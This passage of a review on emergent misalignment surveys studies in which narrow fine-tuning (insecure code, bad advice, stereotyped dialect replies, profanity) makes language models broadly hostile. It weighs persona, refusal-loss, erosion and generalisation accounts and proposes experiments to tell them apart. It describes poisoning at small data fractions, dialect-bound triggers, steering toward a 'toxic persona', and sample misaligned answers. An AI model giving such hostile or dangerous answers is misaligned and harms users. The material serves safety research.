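Different degrees of the same weakening cannot explain this pattern. The insecure-code model's worse answers to the innocent questions could, on their own, mean that it lost more of the same safety training than the jailbroken model, but its remaining refusals make that unlikely. Refusal loss and a harmful disposition must therefore be at least partly separate changes, and a model can have either without much of the other.

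The comparison is imperfect because every answer in the insecure-code dataset was harmful, compared with one in fifty in the jailbreak dataset. A model trained only on compliance with harmful requests might have produced more harmful content unprompted than the jailbroken model did. That would weaken the claim that jailbreaking doesn't change a model's disposition, but it wouldn't explain why a model trained entirely on insecure code still refuses harmful requests.

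### Is it known safety loss under a new name?

The same referee, identified only as Referee 2, doubted that the phenomenon was new. Arditi and colleagues had already shown that a single direction in a model's activations controls refusal, so the referee argued that it "isn't surprising that a narrow dataset can unlearn refusal" on other topics. The referee also called the name "emergent misalignment" hype and proposed "narrow-to-wide misalignment" instead.

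Betley and colleagues replied that the referee had misunderstood. Refusals protect against misuse, where a person wants something harmful. In their experiment the user wants nothing harmful, so there is nothing to refuse, and the harm comes from the model. They cited the jailbroken control as evidence that complying with harmful requests is a separate problem from producing harm the user didn't want.

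A broader version of the objection is harder to answer because safety training does more than teach refusals. The forum post *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* describes a GPT-4o model fine-tuned on the same insecure code and proposes that this training broke the controls developers had added, so the model reverted to the default behaviour of a text predictor.

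Fine-tuning on insecure code can cause misaligned answers even in a model with no safety training to undo, so the insecure code must add something. Betley and colleagues tested such a model, the base version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. After fine-tuning, it answered every question with code, so they placed their questions inside a template for a small web application. The base model trained on insecure code then gave misaligned answers at a high rate, while the one trained on secure code did not.

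Referee 2 objected that the template closely resembles the training data, and the authors agree that it blurs the line between insecure code and a misaligned answer. They used a stricter coherence threshold and checked by hand that most of the remaining answers contained more than bad code. They also cite work at OpenAI in which a version of GPT-4o without safety training became about as misaligned as the ordinary version, even without a template. Together, these results make it unlikely that emergent misalignment is only a loss of safety training.

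Some researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for refusal loss. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025) trained models to stop refusing one kind of request, without showing them any harmful answers. When they removed a Mistral model's refusals on general safety, its refusal score fell from 67 to 10 for cybersecurity and from 96.5 to 39.5 for bias, but only from 100 to 96.5 for toxicity. They call this emergent misalignment, but they measured only refusals, so it is refusal loss under Betley and colleagues' distinction. Their results also show that refusal loss can spread from one topic to others, so spread alone doesn't show whether a model has become misaligned in Betley and colleagues' sense or has only stopped refusing.

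The referee had a better case about the word "emergent". The supplement to the *Nature* article defends it with a common machine-learning definition, under which an ability is emergent if large models have it and small ones don't. But the blog post on jailbroken models notes that even models with half a billion weights show the effect, and quotes the original preprint, which distinguishes its use of the word from "arising from scale". *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* objects to presenting the effect as surprising, since the harm depends predictably on the training data. Rewriting the same content from advice into code, or the reverse, cut misalignment by an average of 52.5%. These are fair criticisms of the name, but they don't show that the effect is refusal loss.

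### Slurs in answer to hostile prompts

The slurs in the dialect study fit either account, because a model that had only lost its refusals and one that had become hostile might both answer a hostile prompt with the requested abuse. Distinguishing them requires asking the model harmless questions about subjects far from the harmful fine-tuning data.

Abbas and colleagues' main test doesn't settle the matter, because the poisoned models that gave toxic and stereotyped answers to AAVE prompts had been trained on stereotyped answers to AAVE prompts. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that compares harmful fine-tunes with matched benign controls. It counts a change as emergent misalignment only if both the prompt and the harmful content fall outside the training domain. Dangerous medical advice or contempt for some other group would meet that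 standard, but more stereotypes of Black Americans would not.

The small share of harmful data in the dialect study fits refusal loss better than emergent misalignment. In the OpenAI work that Betley and colleagues cite, harmful examples had to make up 75% of the data to cause emergent misalignment with insecure code, and 25% with bad medical advice. They never made up more than 5% in the dialect study, but 2% was enough to jailbreak GPT-4o. The comparison with jailbreaking is rough, because the jailbreak examples showed the model complying with harmful requests, and the dialect study's stereotyped answers may not have.

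Model size supports the same conclusion. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, and the effect was concentrated in models above 200 billion weights. Abbas and colleagues' largest model had seven billion. However, the *Peer Review File* mentions tests of bad advice on a range of models and reports some emergent misalignment in all of them, even the 1B Llama from the dialect study.

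A disposition tied to dialect may also need much less poisoned data than a general one. Clarke and colleagues tied a trait to a user's name with training data that was less than 5% poisoned, although the trait was answering in German and the clean data closely matched the poisoned data. Betley and colleagues trained models that were misaligned only when a trigger was present. The poisoned models could therefore have become hostile in AAVE while staying fairly normal otherwise, and a test that used innocent questions in standard English would miss the hostility.

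### How little visible harm the data needs

If the models did learn hostility, they could produce slurs even though the harmful data contained none. The insecure code that led to broader misalignment contained no abuse, and the OpenAI researchers found that subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice.

Betley and colleagues also tested a dataset of numbers. They told GPT-4o to be "evil and misaligned", had it continue 14,927 number sequences, and then trained another copy on the results with the instruction removed. The sequences often included numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The trained model gave misaligned answers, most often when the question had the same format as the training prompts. Training on sequences that GPT-4o had written without the instruction, or with a benign one, had almost no effect of this kind.

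Fine-tuning can also change a model broadly when a careful reader would find nothing wrong with the data. For *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) wrote 200 questions about economics and had Claude Opus 4 answer each from a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced position. The answers were dry and factually defensible, with no slurs or mentions of parties or politicians. They passed OpenAI's screening of fine-tuning data.

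GPT-4.1 models trained on these answers shifted on subjects that the data didn't cover, including criminal justice and the environment. On most subjects, the models moved in the political direction of their training answers, whether right or left. Some shifts appeared on everyday subjects such as holiday planning. When the researchers instead put five of the training examples in the original model's prompt, it shifted in the same direction but by a smaller amount.

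The opposite shifts are the best evidence that the models learned something from their training data and didn't only lose safety training. Both started from the same model and trained on the same questions, so losing safety training alone should have changed them in much the same way. The shifts affected answers about race. When asked about Black people, the right-leaning model attributed remaining disparities mainly to skills and preferences, not to discrimination.

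Graham and colleagues also tried 85 leading prompts designed to draw out hard-right views and 85 for hard-left views. GPT-4.1 scored how extreme the answers were on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Training data | Hard-right prompts | Hard-left prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Right-leaning economics | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Left-leaning economics | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| False food-safety advice | 0.63 | 0.60 |

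These scores are weaker evidence of a learned ideology. The right-leaning model became more extreme by about the same amount on the hard-left and hard-right prompts, which seems partly to reflect a greater willingness to go along with leading questions. The left-leaning model fits the ideological account better. Most surprisingly, a model trained on 100 conversational answers about music that favoured country songs scored 0.65 on the hard-right prompts, higher than the model trained on right-leaning economics.

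### Good answers in the wrong place

Training a model on answers that are right for their own questions can still lead it to give harmful answers to other questions. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) call this context confusion in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*. They trained four small models on 1,000 questions and answers on topics such as animal breeding, where choosing by sex is normal. They then asked the models 1,000 questions about people, where choosing by sex would be discrimination.

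The models' rate of misaligned answers to these questions rose from 0.6–3.4% before training to 29.2–51.1% afterwards. Llama-3.2-3B, which Abbas and colleagues also used, went from 3.0% to 43.6%. In a second experiment, the models were trained on advice to keep or share research data, then answered questions about matters such as app users' personal data. Their failure rate rose from 0.2–2.4% to 11.9–31.2%.

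The harm stayed narrow. The trained models had learned a habit, such as choosing by sex, and applied it where it was inappropriate. They hadn't become malicious, and there is no sign that they had generally lost their safety training. On Betley and colleagues' eight questions, none of them gave misaligned answers more than 2% of the time.

Bakman and colleagues wrote test questions that resembled the training questions, then revised them to be more challenging, so the models would probably fail less often on ordinary questions. Rewording the privacy questions reduced the failure rate, but it stayed well above that of the original models.

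Context confusion could help explain how stereotypes spread from AAVE prompts to standard English in the dialect study. It explains the slurs less well, because it carries over behaviour from the training data, which reportedly contained no slurs. But Bakman and colleagues also report finding context confusion in Dolly. This is another reason to compare against a clean fine-tune, since reading the Dolly answers one by one wouldn't show how training on them affects a model's behaviour in other contexts.

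### Swearing without harmful advice

The forum post *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code* describes an attempt to train a model on foul language without harmful content, nearly the reverse of the dialect study.

In one experiment, a model wrote short explanations of topics taken from Wikipedia titles, and another rewrote them with frequent swearing but the same facts. Two models checked the rewrites and rejected any that were hostile to the reader or demeaning about a people or place. About 2,000 passed. One copy of Llama-3.1-8B was fine-tuned on these and another on the polite originals. Both copies then answered the questions from the insecure-code experiment.

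The swearing model's answers scored badly for alignment, in large part because the judge penalised swearing. The author changed the judge and told it to ignore profanity, but it still gave some harmless answers low scores. The author then read the 75 lowest-scoring answers and counted only about 10 as clearly malicious and two more as merely selfish. The polite copy produced no malicious answers.

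Most of the rest were rude, less coherent than usual or politically radical, and the author thought they all sounded like someone who swears a lot. A few were worse, including one that asked the user to track down a woman who had left and described her in degrading sexual terms. The author compares these to how unpleasant people really behave, in contrast to the cartoonish evil of the insecure-code models.

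This was one small experiment, and the person who designed it also did most of the rating. Still, it suggests that a model can learn to use offensive words freely without becoming broadly malicious. A slur from a poisoned model is therefore weak evidence of a harmful disposition unless the rest of the answer is also hostile. An LLM judge may also be biased by an answer's vocabulary and rate it as more harmful than it is.

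The author planned to repeat the experiment with AAVE, and to test whether the swear words themselves caused the bad answers. The second test would give the original model the start of a profane answer, up to the first swear word, and let it write the rest. If its continuations were as bad as the fine-tuned model's, fine-tuning might only have made the first swear word more likely, and the rest of the answer might reflect behaviour the original model already had.

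## Why the behaviour spreads: evidence from inside the model

A model fine-tuned on insecure code or bad medical advice can give harmful answers about almost anything, and researchers who have studied the activations of such models disagree about why. Training may strengthen an unpleasant character that the model could already imitate. Giving harmful answers in general may be easier to learn than giving them only on one topic. Training may weaken the model's earlier alignment, which is close to what Abbas and colleagues proposed for the slurs. Or the model may treat new prompts like the training prompts they resemble.

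### A character the model already knew

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, compared GPT-4o's activations before and after fine-tuning on insecure code or on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites each list of activations **h** as a sum of a few "features":

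$$\mathbf{h} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_i a_i \mathbf{d}_i$$

Each feature has a fixed direction **d**ᵢ, **b** is a constant, and *a*ᵢ measures how strongly the feature is present. Only a few features are present at any one word, so researchers can guess what a feature stands for by reading the texts that activate it most.

The autoencoder had 2.1 million features. The team picked the 1,000 that rose most after fine-tuning and tested each by steering, which means adding a multiple of **d**ᵢ to the activations while the model runs. The feature with the most control over misalignment, which they named the "toxic persona", responded to toxic speech by morally dubious characters and to jailbreaks that ask a model to play a role. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed such answers. Several of the other strong features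 related to sarcasm.

Their explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character in pretraining. Strengthening a character who gives bad advice makes the bad training answers more probable, so fine-tuning strengthens it, and the character's other habits come along. One can think of the training answers as evidence about who is writing:

$$\frac{P(\text{reckless} \mid \text{data})}{P(\text{careful} \mid \text{data})} = \frac{P(\text{reckless})}{P(\text{careful})} \times \prod_i \frac{p(a_i \mid u_i, \text{reckless})}{p(a_i \mid u_i, \text{careful})}$$

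Suppose the odds that an author is reckless start at 1 to 1,000, and each bad answer is twice as likely to come from a reckless author as from a careful one. Ten such answers bring the odds to about even. Fine-tuning doesn't carry out this calculation, but the comparison helps explain why training on insecure code did so little harm when the user had asked for it. A careful author would also write insecure code for a security class, so those examples barely change the odds.

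Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tested whether this subspace exists before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf gave Qwen2.5-14B the same answers twice, once after describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after describing the speaker as cautious. Because the answers were identical, the difference in activations reflected the supposed speaker and not the content. In each of four subject areas, Nadaf reduced these differences to four directions in a space of 5,120 dimensions. The four sets of directions overlapped 657 times as much as random sets would.

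Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while erasing these directions from its activations, much as Arditi and colleagues had erased the refusal direction. The share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0%. Erasing the same number of random directions left it at 27.5%. Nadaf also added the directions to the original model, which had no harmful fine-tuning. The share of misaligned answers rose from zero to 45.4% as the directions were added more strongly. Adding a random direction at the same strength had no effect.

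However, the erasure also stopped the model from giving the bad advice it was being trained on, and its score for doing so fell from 0.902 to 0.000. Nadaf may have removed the model's ability to portray any bad character, which would explain why broad misalignment didn't develop. The random directions may also have carried less of the model's normal activity than the persona directions, so erasing them would have disrupted the model less. The experiment shows that broad misalignment needs something in the persona directions, but it doesn't show that those directions represent little besides a malicious character.

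The evidence that such directions can cause harm is stronger than the evidence that fine-tuning works only through them. When Nadaf erased them from an already misaligned model, only 36% of the misalignment went away. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found a similar mismatch in open models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. Steering Gemma 3 27B along a "harmful jailbreak persona" feature made 62% of its answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after harmful fine-tuning. Randomly chosen features almost never had such an effect. But in two of their four models, the feature that best caused misalignment could not be used to remove it across subjects.

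*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) questions whether the phenomenon is robust. It reports that misalignment was highly sensitive to minor properties of the training data, and finds only limited evidence of a stable internal signature. Nadaf replies that this internal evidence is a correlation between successive versions of a model and involved no intervention. This is a fair objection to drawing causal conclusions from it, though Nadaf's own interventions cover only one model.

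### Broad harm may be easier to learn

A model can fit a set of harmful answers on one subject by learning to be harmful on that subject or by learning to be harmful in general. Soligo, Turner and colleagues compared these solutions in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026). According to the summary in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026), the general solution was much easier to reach, as measured by efficiency and stability. Roughly, a solution is efficient if a small change to the weights fits the data well, and stable if small disturbances to the weights don't spoil the fit.

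To get the narrow solution, the trainer has to ask for it. One way is to add a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. In a common form, the training objective becomes

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{narrow}} + \lambda \sum_{x} \sum_{y} p_0(y \mid x) \log \frac{p_0(y \mid x)}{p_\theta(y \mid x)}$$

where *x* runs over prompts outside the training subject, *y* over possible outputs, *p*₀ is the original model, *p*_θ is the model in training, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the original model refuses some hostile request 99% of the time and answers it 1% of the time. If fine-tuning made it do each half the time, the penalty for that prompt would be about 0.64 (before multiplying by λ). If nothing changed, it would be zero. A general tendency to do harm incurs this cost on every outside prompt,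 while a habit confined to one subject avoids it, so with a large enough λ the narrow solution becomes the cheaper one.

The penalty shows that a narrow solution exists and that ordinary training usually doesn't find it. Zhang and colleagues looked for other ways to reach it by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice under several learning-rate schedules. They wanted a run that fitted the data at least as well as another but stayed better aligned elsewhere. On their larger question sets, the biggest such advantage in alignment was about four points out of 100. That fits the idea that training tends towards the general solution, although the test covered only one model and one dataset.

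The order in which models learn is harder to explain, because if the general solution were easier, broad misalignment should appear as soon as the model learns the task. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, models that became misaligned after training on insecure code had learned 93% of the task, on average, before they showed any misalignment. Betley and colleagues also found that Qwen2.5-Coder-32B began to write insecure code before its misalignment rose. With bad medical advice, however, misalignment in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* appeared after only 38.6% of the learning, perhaps because the test questions were also about safety and harm.

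These results may be compatible. Further training can keep making the target answers more probable even after a model reliably writes insecure code, so the model could learn a narrow solution first and move to the general one later. In that case, "easier" would mean that the general solution fits the training data better for its size, not that the model learns it first.

In the dialect study, the ordinary examples from Dolly may have worked like a weak version of the penalty. Training on them rewarded normal answers to normal questions, which would discourage a model from becoming hostile everywhere. But Dolly has few, if any, hostile prompts, so it did little to preserve how the model responded to them.

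### Does fine-tuning wear away alignment?

Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, argues that the model already had the harmful behaviour after pretraining, that alignment suppressed it, and that fine-tuning undid the suppression. This comes closest to the claim that Abbas and colleagues make about slurs.

The study compares three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B: the base model, the chat model, and the chat model after fine-tuning on insecure code. One test measured the probability each version assigned to a given answer. The table shows the average log-probability over 400 examples from each of four datasets. A number closer to zero means a more probable answer.

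| Answers scored | Base model | Chat model | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answers to factual questions | −43.1 | −77.5 | −33.9 |
| Ordinary helpful answers (Alpaca) | −95.3 | −123.9 | −81.9 |
| Compliance with harmful requests | −171.2 | −235.3 | −164.7 |
| Implicitly toxic answers | −115.2 | −187.1 | −100.9 |

The chat model assigns much lower probability to toxic answers than the base model does, and fine-tuning on insecure code reverses this. The same happens with true and helpful answers, which safety training has no reason to suppress, so the reversal for toxic answers does not by itself show that alignment has weakened. In an appendix, Giordani reports no significant difference between harmful and harmless datasets.

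A more modest reading is that chat training made the model strongly favour its own phrasing, so that almost anyone else's text became improbable, and that further fine-tuning weakened this preference. In eight of the nine datasets, the fine-tuned model assigned the answers a higher probability than the base model did, so it hadn't simply returned to its starting point.

A second test looked for alignment inside the model. At each layer *l*, Giordani averaged the activations of the chat and base models over the first 64 tokens of insecure-code answers and subtracted one from the other:

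$$\mathbf{v}_l = \boldsymbol{\mu}_l^{\text{chat}} - \boldsymbol{\mu}_l^{\text{base}}$$

The test then measured how far each model's activations lay along this "alignment direction". The fine-tuned model's activations stayed close to the chat model's in the early layers and moved towards the base model's from about layer 30 of 64.

This is suggestive, but **v** contains everything that chat training changed on those examples, including tone, formatting and safety. The drift also looked similar when Giordani used harmless data. Giordani takes that as a sign that the erosion is general, but it could equally mean that the test measures a general loss of chat training, of which safety may be only a small part. Giordani did not compare the results with a model fine-tuned on harmless code. Such a model might drift just as far and still be aligned, since the secure-code models of Betley and colleagues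 stayed aligned.

Another test compared the training signals from two datasets of insecure code, one where the user had asked for insecure code and one where the user hadn't. The signals pointed in unrelated or opposite directions, which Giordani interprets as training for and against alignment. But the opposition may come from the arithmetic, because the calculation first subtracted the average of all the examples. If two equally large groups score 10 and 12 on some measure, subtracting the average of 11 leaves −1 and +1, which are opposites even though the original scores were close. The test does show that the model distinguishes the two kinds of request.

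Giordani also found that one of the main differences between the chat and base models on insecure code closely matched the main difference on toxic answers. A shared direction would explain how damage on one subject could spread to others, much as the weights that Orgad and colleagues pruned supported several kinds of harm. But Giordani did not test whether removing or restoring the direction changed behaviour.

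*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* provides better support. Models that started out better aligned lost more alignment (a correlation of −0.60), as one would expect if they had more to lose. According to the paper, though, these models may just be more sensitive to fine-tuning of any kind.

The main evidence against erosion is that models with no safety training also become misaligned. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found this with a version of GPT-4o that scored only 7% for misalignment before the harmful fine-tuning, because of a few narrow problems such as suggesting suicide to vulnerable users. When reinforcement learning rewarded wrong answers, a version of the reasoning model o3-mini trained without safety data became more misaligned than the ordinary version. These models had still learned to be helpful assistants, so the harmful training could have weakened that behaviour, but not a habit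 of refusing.

If fine-tuning merely undid alignment, the fine-tuned model should also behave like the pretrained model. Zhang and colleagues compared the two on each of 320 questions about harmful matters. All seven fine-tuned models scored significantly differently from the pretrained ones, and the average correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.30. The pretrained models follow instructions poorly, which makes the comparison less reliable. Even so, a correlation of 0.30 leaves most of the variation unexplained, so some of the behaviour seems to come from the fine-tuning data.

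### Generalising to similar prompts

The fourth account is that the behaviour spreads through ordinary generalisation. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* found that the further a prompt was from the training data, the less harmful the answer tended to be (a correlation of −0.73). In the original models the correlation was close to zero (−0.07), so fine-tuning created the pattern. Zhang and colleagues found something similar with a different method: the more a test prompt's activations overlapped with those of the training prompts before fine-tuning, the more similarly fine-tuning changed both.

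Format matters as well as subject, as shown by the 52.5% average drop after rewriting advice as code, or code as advice. Conversely, when Betley and colleagues asked insecure-code models to answer ordinary questions as Python strings, every model gave more misaligned answers, including some that had seemed unaffected.

*Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that after further training on harmless data, GPT-4o could appear to be fixed but still misbehave when a prompt resembled the original coding tasks. This is easier to explain if the misbehaviour depends on how closely a prompt resembles the harmful training data than if the fine-tuning changed the model's behaviour across the board.

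But distance is a limited predictor of harmfulness. When the researchers paraphrased the test questions, harmfulness changed a good deal, but its correlation with distance was only −0.23, −0.03 and +0.07 in the three models tested. In three of the four training datasets, the closer prompts were also more open-ended, which leaves more room for a harmful answer. The −0.73 correlation comes from the best layer in each model, with prompts averaged in groups of up to 20, so it overstates how well distance predicts any single answer.

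Even with a perfect measure of distance, we could predict only which prompts get harmful answers. We still couldn't explain why a model trained on bad code talks about enslaving people instead of, say, making careless arithmetic mistakes.

### Where the accounts conflict

The findings conflict most sharply on whether different kinds of harmful training move a model in the same direction. Nadaf found that three models, trained separately on medical, financial and sports advice, shifted in nearly the same way, with a similarity of 0.90 on a scale where 1 means identical. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* found a similarity of 0.77 between medical and financial advice in Olmo-3.1-32B, but −0.04 between medical advice and insecure code.

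The next experiment in the same paper tested whether erasing one model's misalignment direction from another would reduce misalignment. The Olmo model trained on medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Erasing its own misalignment direction lowered this to 1.30%, but erasing the direction found in the insecure-code model raised it to 15.28%. If there were a single direction for misalignment, both erasures should have lowered the rate.

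All three of Nadaf's models were trained on advice, and the two sets of results agree for models of that kind. Bad advice on different subjects seems to produce a similar change, while insecure code produces a different one. Wang and colleagues also found that each dataset strengthened its own mixture of persona features, with the mixture for insecure code the least like the others. The model may therefore have several unpleasant personas to draw on, which is a problem for the idea of a single evil persona but not for the idea of personas in general.

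*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* rejects the persona explanation more broadly. It reports that ordinary models told to act evil showed almost no relation between distance and harm on average (−0.08), unlike the fine-tuned models. But individual values ranged from −0.66 to +0.69, and for Olmo the instruction produced about as strong a pattern as fine-tuning did. The comparison shows that fine-tuning isn't the same as an instruction to be evil, but a persona could also produce the distance effect if certain kinds of prompt bring it out more strongly. In that case, similarity would determine where the harm appears, and the persona would determine what form it takes.

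Erosion and personas can also occur together. Vetter and colleagues found that harmful fine-tuning strengthened features for jailbreaks, sarcasm and manipulation, and weakened features for refusal, safety and the model's identity as an assistant. In Llama-3.1-8B, strengthening a weakened feature for claims about its role as an assistant cut misaligned answers from 22.9% to 1.7%. Losing the assistant's character and gaining a worse one may partly be the same change.

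Nadaf's measurements of the first step of training also suggest a mixture. A step on insecure code pushed the model towards misaligned answers slightly more than a step on the same code written for a class. But a step on harmless chat data pushed it that way at least as directly. Most of the initial push therefore had nothing to do with harmful content, and the apparent intent behind the code added only a little.

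These results rule out erosion as the whole explanation of emergent misalignment. Erosion could still fully explain the dialect study, because the models there were answering hostile requests, which weaker refusals would allow.

### A hostile question after training on stereotypes

If fine-tuning on stereotypes strengthens a contemptuous character in the model, a hostile question would readily bring out that character, and it would use slurs because such characters use them in pretraining text. It should also show contempt for other groups, sometimes without being asked. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature became noticeably more active when only 5% of the training data was harmful, even though the model still scored zero for misalignment. The most heavily poisoned models in the dialect study were also trained on 5% harmful data. Their character could have shifted without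 affecting their answers to innocent questions, and a hostile prompt might then have revealed the change.

The easier-solution account predicts much the same answers, but emphasises the role of the rest of the training data. A general habit of demeaning people would spread unless it raised the loss on other examples. The Dolly examples would limit the habit on everyday questions but not on hostile ones.

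If fine-tuning has weakened the model's alignment, the model should produce slurs when a prompt asks for them, whether or not the prompt is in AAVE, and should also comply with unrelated harmful requests. It should not be especially likely to produce abuse that the prompt didn't ask for. The base model, given the same prompt in a form it can follow, should produce similar abuse about as often.

If the behaviour spreads through similarity to the poisoned prompts, the most similar prompts should get the worst answers. These are hostile prompts in AAVE about Black people, followed by standard-English prompts on the same subject, then requests about other groups or about malware. Abbas and colleagues remark that prompts containing the word "Black" met less resistance, which fits this account, though similarity alone doesn't explain why the answers go beyond stereotypes to slurs.

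The dialect study used Llama models with one billion and three billion weights, smaller than any model whose activations these researchers examined. Models that small may not represent characters as distinctly, so the persona evidence in particular may not apply to them.

### Is memorised text necessary?

All four accounts require the model to have learned from pretraining which words abusive people use. This is general knowledge of language, and none of the accounts requires the model to recite a passage from its training data.

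Vetter and colleagues came closest to testing whether the original wording matters. They searched a million web pages for those that most strongly activated the harmful persona features and found stories about villains, accounts of domination, and a lot of mockery. They then fine-tuned models on up to 1,000 of these texts, lightly edited and paired with suitable prompts. In the run with the most misalignment, 4.6% of answers were misaligned and about a third were incoherent.

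GPT-4o-mini instead used the pages as inspiration for new questions and answers. After training on these, Gemma 3 gave misaligned answers up to 10.4% of the time, with less than 10% of answers incoherent. The rate was 4.0% under the same settings when the questions and answers were inspired by random pages. The model therefore didn't need the original wording to pick up the behaviour, and training on that wording alone worked badly. Vetter and colleagues suggest that the synthetic answers may attach an existing persona to the assistant's role without teaching the model a new one.

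They couldn't tell whether the question-and-answer form or the machine-written style made the difference. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest it was the form. They fine-tuned models on answers that people had written to chemistry questions on a public forum, and the most down-voted answers caused broad misalignment. The most up-voted answers caused some too, so not all of it came from bad content. The poison in the dialect study had both the form and the style, since ChatGPT-4o wrote it as replies to prompts. It was therefore in a form that can change how a model behaves as an assistant, even without containing the slurs.

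## Experiments that separate the explanations

A slur in response to a hostile prompt is consistent with every explanation considered so far, so collecting more such responses won't distinguish between them. Researchers need to test situations in which the explanations predict different results. They also need to rule out capability loss, in which fine-tuning has made the model less competent. A less competent model gives more wrong or confused answers, and a judge may score some of them as harmful.

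### What each explanation predicts

The table lists what each explanation predicts for a poisoned model. The last two rows concern whether a control model behaves the same way.

| Test | Verbatim memorisation | Trigger-bound association | Refusal loss | Harmful disposition | Capability loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap of outputs with the poison | Long exact matches | Little | Little | Little | Little |
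| Removing the trigger | Less copying, if the trigger prompted it | Harm mostly disappears | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Harmful requests on unrelated topics | Refuses | Refuses unless the trigger is present | Complies | May still refuse | Answers badly |
| Neutral questions | Normal answers | Normal unless the trigger is present | Normal answers | Some harmful answers | Wrong or confused answers |
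| Same behaviour in a clean fine-tune? | No | No | Yes, as far as ordinary data weakens refusals | No | Yes, as far as ordinary data reduces competence |
| Same behaviour in a matched benign control? | No | No | Yes, as far as answering those prompts weakens refusals | No | Mostly |

These predictions assume that only one explanation is true of a model. More than one can be true of a real model, so its results may match different columns in different rows. No single row is enough to separate the explanations. Refusal loss and a harmful disposition look the same in the first two rows, and telling them apart requires testing the model on both unrelated harmful requests and neutral questions, as Betley and colleagues did with their jailbroken control.

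### Overlap and triggers

The overlap test searches for long strings that the outputs share with the poison, since short matches may be coincidence. It is useful to compare the outputs with a second set of stereotyped replies as well, produced by the same writer in the same way but never used to train the model. If the outputs overlap just as much with this set, the model has learned a style rather than memorised specific text. A lack of overlap, like the absence of slurs from the poison, rules out only copying from the poison.

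Researchers would remove the trigger in the dialect study by rewriting each AAVE prompt in standard English. The rewriting can easily also change the tone, the swearing or the clarity of the request. Saxena's experiments on semantic containment showed that triggers survive some paraphrasing, so the rewriting can leave part of the trigger in place. Any harmful output that remains may therefore be a response to that part of the trigger rather than general harm.

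The scoring can also mislead, because a classifier may rate answers in African-American English as more toxic regardless of what they mean. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) reports that toxicity datasets often associate the toxic label with the dialect itself. One remedy is to translate all the answers into standard English before scoring them.

### Harmful requests and neutral questions

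Requests for malware or help with fraud are unrelated to racial stereotypes, so a poisoned model that complies with them has probably lost some of its general tendency to refuse. The main risk is omitting a baseline, because a very small chat model may comply with many such requests before fine-tuning.

A neutral question must leave the model free to answer well or badly. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* used unfinished sentences for this, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". A DeepSeek model fine-tuned on secure code completed it with "end the friendship". The version fine-tuned on insecure code described tracking the person down with a gun.

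A model can give a bad answer to a neutral question without having a harmful disposition. Hao and Andrews (2026), in *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, fine-tuned a small Qwen model on ordinary datasets, including customer support, finance and fiction. Several of the resulting models appeared misaligned when tested with the questions and judging method from the original work on emergent misalignment. But when Hao and Andrews read the answers, they found that many didn't show misalignment. The fiction model answered a worried question about scuba diving with rambling, story-like prose. The customer-support model told a user that it was safe to push a metal rod into one hole of an electrical outlet, apparently because it lacked the knowledge to answer correctly.

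Hao and Andrews separate three things that a judge may lump together: harm on the training topic, material from the training topic that leaks into open questions, and a general shift in character. They count only the general shift as emergent misalignment. When they described the training data to the judge and told it to look only for such a shift, the measured rates of emergent misalignment fell. Jan Betley replied in the comments that the distinction matters more for comparing models than for showing that emergent misalignment exists, because one model may score higher only by leaking more training material.

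By the same distinction, a poisoned model that answers a question about a noisy neighbour with a stereotype of Black people shows leakage from its training topic, not a general shift in character.

### The two kinds of control

A model fine-tuned only on ordinary data shows the effect of that data. It needs as many training steps as the poisoned model, because the amount of training affects the result. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, DeepSeek-V3.1 showed no significant loss of alignment after 8 steps on insecure code, but a large loss by the end of training, at about 40 steps. The simplest way to match the number of steps is to replace each poisoned example with another ordinary one.

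But a clean fine-tune doesn't show whether unusual training data does damage merely by being unusual. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on two harmless but odd datasets: 5,000 exchanges expressing unpopular tastes in areas such as art and music, and 200 factual answers on subjects such as manure and stool samples. On the eight questions from the original work, 5.9% of the first model's coherent answers and 4.5% of the second's counted as misaligned. Another team's model had scored 4.0% after training on deliberately misaligned code, so a rate of a few percent is weak evidence of whether the training data was harmful.

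The dialect poison also had up to 200 examples, and AAVE prompts are unusual in a dataset like Dolly. A matched benign control accounts for this by pairing the same AAVE prompts with harmless replies. If the poisoned model is more harmful than this control, the difference must come from the replies.

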